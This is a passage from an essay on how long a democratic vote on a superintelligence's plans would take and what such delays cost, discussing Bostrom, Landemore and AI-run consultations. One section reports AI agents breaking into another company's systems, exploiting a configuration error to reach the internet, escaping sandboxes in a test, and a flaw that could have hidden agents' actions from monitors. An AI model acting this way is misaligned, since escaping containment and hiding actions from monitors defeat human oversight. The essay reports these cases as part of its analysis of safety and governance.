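Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement quickly by leaving out the hardest part. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains that richer countries want everyone to share data on new pathogens fast, while poorer ones want a guarantee that they will get the resulting vaccines. Governments can't start considering ratification until they agree on an annex about this, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*. WHO's *Member States reiterate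 commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that in November 2026 they were aiming to finish it by May 2027. The ageing plan promises everyone the treatment for free, which would avoid that dispute, but governments could still argue for years about the ban.

### What happens to AI in the meantime

AI could change greatly during procedures this long. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months. At the slower rate, the length would grow nearly fivefold during a nine-month Swiss referendum and about 27-fold during the Irish procedure. The trend may not hold, and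 METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours.

AI companies also say that AI is taking over some of the research that improves it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was beginning to improve itself across the industry. The writer Ramez Naam disputes that progress is compounding. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Even if progress is only steady, the evidence an assembly hears about rival AIs could be out of date by the time the electorate votes.

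Developers have shown that they can pause training for short periods. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it moved resources to safety. One reason was that its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In September OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models, after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

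A nine-month vote would need a pause about 25 times as long as the one in September. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, whereas the company and its rivals would all have to wait for the voters to decide.

Someone would also have to keep the superintelligence contained throughout the campaign. During the September pause, OpenAI asked AI agents to try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws before resuming training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

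Those agents were far less capable than a superintelligence. The builders could reduce the danger by switching the superintelligence off once it had delivered its plan and the evidence for it. It couldn't then campaign or escape, but it also couldn't answer questions voters thought of later.

### The price of a year

At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of the 8.2 billion alive. Suppose that a good plan would end all these deaths, a bad one would kill everyone, and only people already alive count. Let *r* be the risk that the plan is bad, *d* the share of people who die in a year, and Δ the amount by which a year's delay reduces the risk. Acting now saves an average share of 1 − *r*. Waiting a year saves (1 − *d*) × (1 − *r* + Δ), so it is better if

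Δ > *d* × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *d*).

If the risk starts at 1%, a year's delay has to reduce it by about 0.76 percentage points, to roughly 0.24%. If it starts at 50%, a reduction of 0.38 points is enough, because the plan would have killed half of the people who die during the wait anyway.

The same reasoning gives a price for other delays when the initial risk is low:

| Delay | Deaths in that time | Necessary cut in risk |
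|---|---|---|
| 11 days, like OpenAI's September pause | 1.9 million | 0.02 points |
| 9 months, like the Swiss referendum | 47 million | 0.57 points |
| 19 months, like the Irish procedure | 98 million | 1.2 points |

Waiting reduces the risk only if somebody learns something or fixes something. Suppose the plan has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and voters will get a good plan soon after they reject a bad one. A vote that takes nine months is then worth the delay only if it has at least an 11% chance of stopping a bad plan, and the chance must be higher if voters might also reject a good one. A procedure that includes independent tests should easily meet that threshold. A referendum without them may not, because everyone would be relying on the superintelligence's own description of its plan.

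The calculation leaves out several things. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, and anybody who gives those lives much weight should accept a far longer delay for a small cut in risk. The ageing plan also wouldn't prevent every death. If it prevented two thirds of them, the cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay would fall to about half a percentage point. But a rival might finish a dangerous AI during the campaign, in which case waiting would raise the risk.

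The formula counts only survival, which is its most important limitation for this plan. If everyone lived for a thousand years under an AI that treated them badly and could never be replaced, that would count as a complete success. The ban on rivals makes such an outcome possible, so the figures understate the case for taking time over the decision.

### Bostrom's short pause

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a much fuller calculation of this kind. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it therefore increases life expectancy, compared with never launching it, if

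(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any *x* below about 97%.

That figure assumes that the only alternative is never to launch. If launching later is also possible, the best time to launch depends on how quickly safety improves. The longest useful delays come when safety improves at a moderate rate, because a short wait is enough if it improves very fast, and waiting gains little if it barely improves.

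Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after the system is built, when researchers can test it directly. In his model, improvement is very rapid for some weeks or months and fast for perhaps another year, followed by diminishing returns. Under many assumptions, the best policy is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

Bostrom doesn't discuss a vote, but this answers the worry about time better than he may have intended. A nine-month referendum would fit inside many of those pauses, and so might the 19-month Irish procedure. If researchers needed the time for testing anyway, holding the vote alongside their work would cause no extra deaths. Voters would also have better evidence if they voted after the main results arrived.

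Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Work might continue in secret, countries might accuse one another of cheating, or a brief moratorium might become permanent. A published voting date would help prevent a permanent moratorium, but not secret work or accusations of cheating.

His model also suggests a way to reduce the time pressure on voters. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence, waiting 50 years to launch a superintelligence would cause fewer deaths than waiting ten years would today. Similarly, if the superintelligence's builders could release the ageing treatment first, voters could spend decades considering the ban. The treatment is much more urgent than the ban, but putting them in one package makes the ban seem equally urgent.

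In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted on a forum, Bostrom stressed that an overall judgement would also depend on other important factors. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds such caveats inadequate. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom chose to publish the analysis that leaves out future generations and postpone the one that includes them. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these odds. He thinks most would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed in an AI disaster they would take for a chance to live to 1,000.

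Haggstrom's main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that unanimity is too much to ask, but thinks "a solid majority of the world's population" is a reasonable minimum. He is right that a life-expectancy calculation doesn't entitle anyone to gamble with other people's lives. His guess about what most people would accept is less certain, because a ninety-year-old woman and the parents of a healthy child might answer very differently. A vote would show whether he or Bostrom better understands what people want, but some people would die before the result.

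### Voting once on a charter

People could save the most time by voting on a charter before there is a plan. The charter would set conditions that every plan must meet, such as offering everyone the same terms and allowing people to reverse it. Once voters had approved the charter, an assembly or court could check each plan against it in weeks.

Adopting a charter before a superintelligence exists, instead of voting on each of its plans, becomes more attractive as the number of plans grows. If the superintelligence submitted one plan a month and each vote took nine months, about nine campaigns would be going on at any time, and few voters would follow them all. The charter would also have human authors, so the superintelligence could not have shaped its wording or campaigned for it.

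Under a charter, however, voters would be approving plans they hadn't seen. Somebody might support a rule allowing "reversible medical programmes" and be horrified to learn what it permitted. Voting on each plan lets people react to its details before agreeing to it. A sensible compromise would let the charter cover limited, reversible plans and require a separate vote on anything permanent. The treatment might then go ahead under the charter, while the ban would need its own referendum.

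### An assembly that is already sitting

A standing assembly would save the months that organisers spend recruiting and teaching members. Since 2019, Belgium's German-speaking community has had a permanent council of 24 citizens, drawn by lot, who choose topics for separate assemblies. South Korea's deliberation on its two reactors took about three months, most of it before the final forum. An assembly whose members were already trained might judge a plan in one month.

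However, a superintelligence or a company would know in advance whom to persuade or bribe. Members who had worked with the same officials and experts for years might also come to think like them. Drawing the voting members shortly before a vote, from a pool of several thousand trained people, would reduce both dangers and keep most of the speed.

### What does silence mean?

A deadline stops a decision from dragging on, but the rules must specify what happens if nobody answers in time. The American constitution treats a president's silence on a bill as approval in some cases and rejection in others. If the president neither signs nor returns a bill within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law, unless Congress has prevented its return by adjourning, in which case it does not.

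International rules can take effect quickly when silence counts as consent. In June 2024 WHO's members adopted changes to the International Health Regulations, which would bind every country that didn't reject them by a deadline. The changes took effect in September 2025, about 15 months later. The Pandemic Agreement, which covers much of the same ground but needs each country's active approval, still isn't open for ratification.

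The same rule would be dangerous for a superintelligence's plans. It could submit a thousand plans on one day, or a plan too long for anyone to read before the deadline, and any plan people failed to reject in time would take effect. If silence meant no, opponents could defeat a plan by delaying the vote until time ran out, and the woman of ninety might die because a committee couldn't agree on an agenda. That harm is serious, but a mistaken delay usually ends when people finally vote, whereas a permanent ban that took effect by accident would remain in force.

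Switzerland avoids much of the problem in emergencies. Its parliament can put an urgent law into force at once, but if citizens demand a referendum, the law lapses after a year unless voters approve it. The government's Covid-19 law took effect in September 2020, and about 60% of voters approved it the following June. A superintelligence might likewise start offering the treatment immediately, and be allowed to continue only if people voted yes within a year. This approach would not work for the ban, because an AI that had already suppressed all its rivals might be too strong to stop after a year.

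### Landemore's three tiers

In August 2026, Landemore proposed dealing with the shortage of time by consulting humanity in three stages, each slower and more thorough than the last.

1. AI models would ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models would turn the answers into an interim draft within months, with results for each region so that real disagreements remained visible.
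2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, in real time, with AI facilitators. They could correct the models' reasons or replace their recommendations.
3. The assemblies and referendums in each country would come next, followed by the global assembly, which could overrule anything from the earlier stages.

The first stage would provide a draft in case AI advanced faster than expected, and the slower stages would take over if there was more time. Landemore suggests using the AI companies' own chatbots for the first stage, because no government can reach as many people. ChatGPT had passed a billion monthly users by June 2026. She would have the United Nations convene the final assembly, so that companies didn't own the result.

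The proposed worldwide constitution for AI would be closer to a charter than to a vote on any single plan. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which still has influence. She expects countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint research and favourable supplies of chips. Those penalties would work only if the countries with the chips were willing to impose them.

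Landemore concedes that the first stage would gather views from an unrepresentative part of humanity. The AI models used in that stage could also narrow the range of views. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 AI models with the World Values Survey and found that some were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. Having several models debate the draft would leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control all the models.

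She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. This is persuasive for a document that people can amend, but not for a permanent plan, because anyone left out of the first round would have no later chance to take part. A chatbot consultation could inform a vote on the ban but couldn't replace it, because about a quarter of humanity was still offline in 2025.

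### What AI-run consultations have done

Landemore tells Anthropic that its own researchers have already shown the first stage can work. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI should follow. According to Anthropic's account, people proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The researchers turned the popular statements into a written constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on the company's own constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution gave less biased answers in some areas.

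This shows that principles from the public can produce a usable AI, but not that the public had any power, since Anthropic chose whether and how to use the principles. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, which a small internal team had written with help from the model and some outside experts.

In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. The interviews covered 159 countries and 70 languages and took one week, far less time than any assembly. A random sample that large would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. But these were volunteers who already used one company's product, so the sample would have included almost no one who avoids AI. They also answered separately, so nobody had to defend a view to someone who disagreed.

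The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, comes closer to deliberation. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. The AI drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group the one with the best predicted rankings. Members criticise it and the AI revises it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) found that people in Britain preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and that groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers also tried it with a representative sample of about 200 people, divided into small groups.

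Those groups had about five members. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, note that the method needs a separate predictive model for each participant, which becomes unmanageable as numbers grow. Another system they discuss, Generative Social Choice, worked with 100 people but never handled more than 20 at once, because the AI could read only a limited amount of text. Larger models may later remove that limit, but nobody would then know whether a summary of five billion opinions had given each of them equal attention.

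Other researchers have tried to predict people's answers without asking them the question. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then answer surveys as it thought they would. The AI matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants did when they took the surveys again two weeks later. If that worked for all of humanity, it might predict a referendum's result in a day and save nine months and 47 million lives. However, ordinary survey questions are about subjects on which people already have views, and few people have a settled opinion about whether one AI should go unrivalled for ever.

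### Can a prediction replace a vote?

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) are optimistic about measuring what humanity wants. They define the will of humanity as everyone's considered preferences about all possible futures, and represent it as an enormous table with a row for each person. Software would estimate the entries, and powerful AI systems would act on them. But turning the table into a single decision still requires a rule, and Konya and colleagues don't say which one to use.

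Revel and Pénigaud argue that better technology can't close that gap. Suppose four voters rank three options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. If only first choices count, A wins with four votes to B's two and C's one. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, B beats A by nine points to eight. Both rules are reasonable, so we can't tell from the rankings alone which option the group wants. People's preferences also change depending on which options they see and whether others are watching.

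That argument is weaker for a ratification vote, because with only two options the two rules always agree. Revel and Pénigaud have three further reasons why even an excellent inference shouldn't be binding:

1. People must be able to see how power changes hands. Anyone can understand that each ballot counts once, but nobody can see how a language model weighs five billion opinions.
2. People must be able to contest the result and hold someone responsible for it. A model can produce a plausible justification for almost any verdict, and it has nothing to lose if the justification is false.
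3. If people accept a judgement because a superintelligence made it, nobody is in a position to challenge it. Their deference is then blind and has no limit.

They conclude that such tools should help the public understand itself, as a compass helps a traveller, and should not decide for it.

Observers at each polling station can check their own part of a worldwide count, even though no voter personally checks the whole, and a recount uses the same ballots. The only good way to check a predicted 62% approval is to ask people, which the prediction was supposed to make unnecessary. A sample of 10,000 people could catch a large error quickly, though it couldn't confirm a narrow majority.

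The objection is even stronger if the superintelligence makes the prediction. It would then both write the plan and supply the approval for it, and a flaw in its understanding of people could corrupt both. Replacing the Last Judge with another prediction would remove the only part of the check that doesn't come from the machine.

If organisers refuse to rely on predictions, people will die during the months that a real vote takes. Organisers could save some of that time by using predictions only to stop plans. If several independent consultations found that hardly anyone wanted the ban, organisers could send the plan back the same week without a campaign. A plan that was predicted to pass would still have to go to a vote. The limit on resubmission would also have to cover plans sent back this way.
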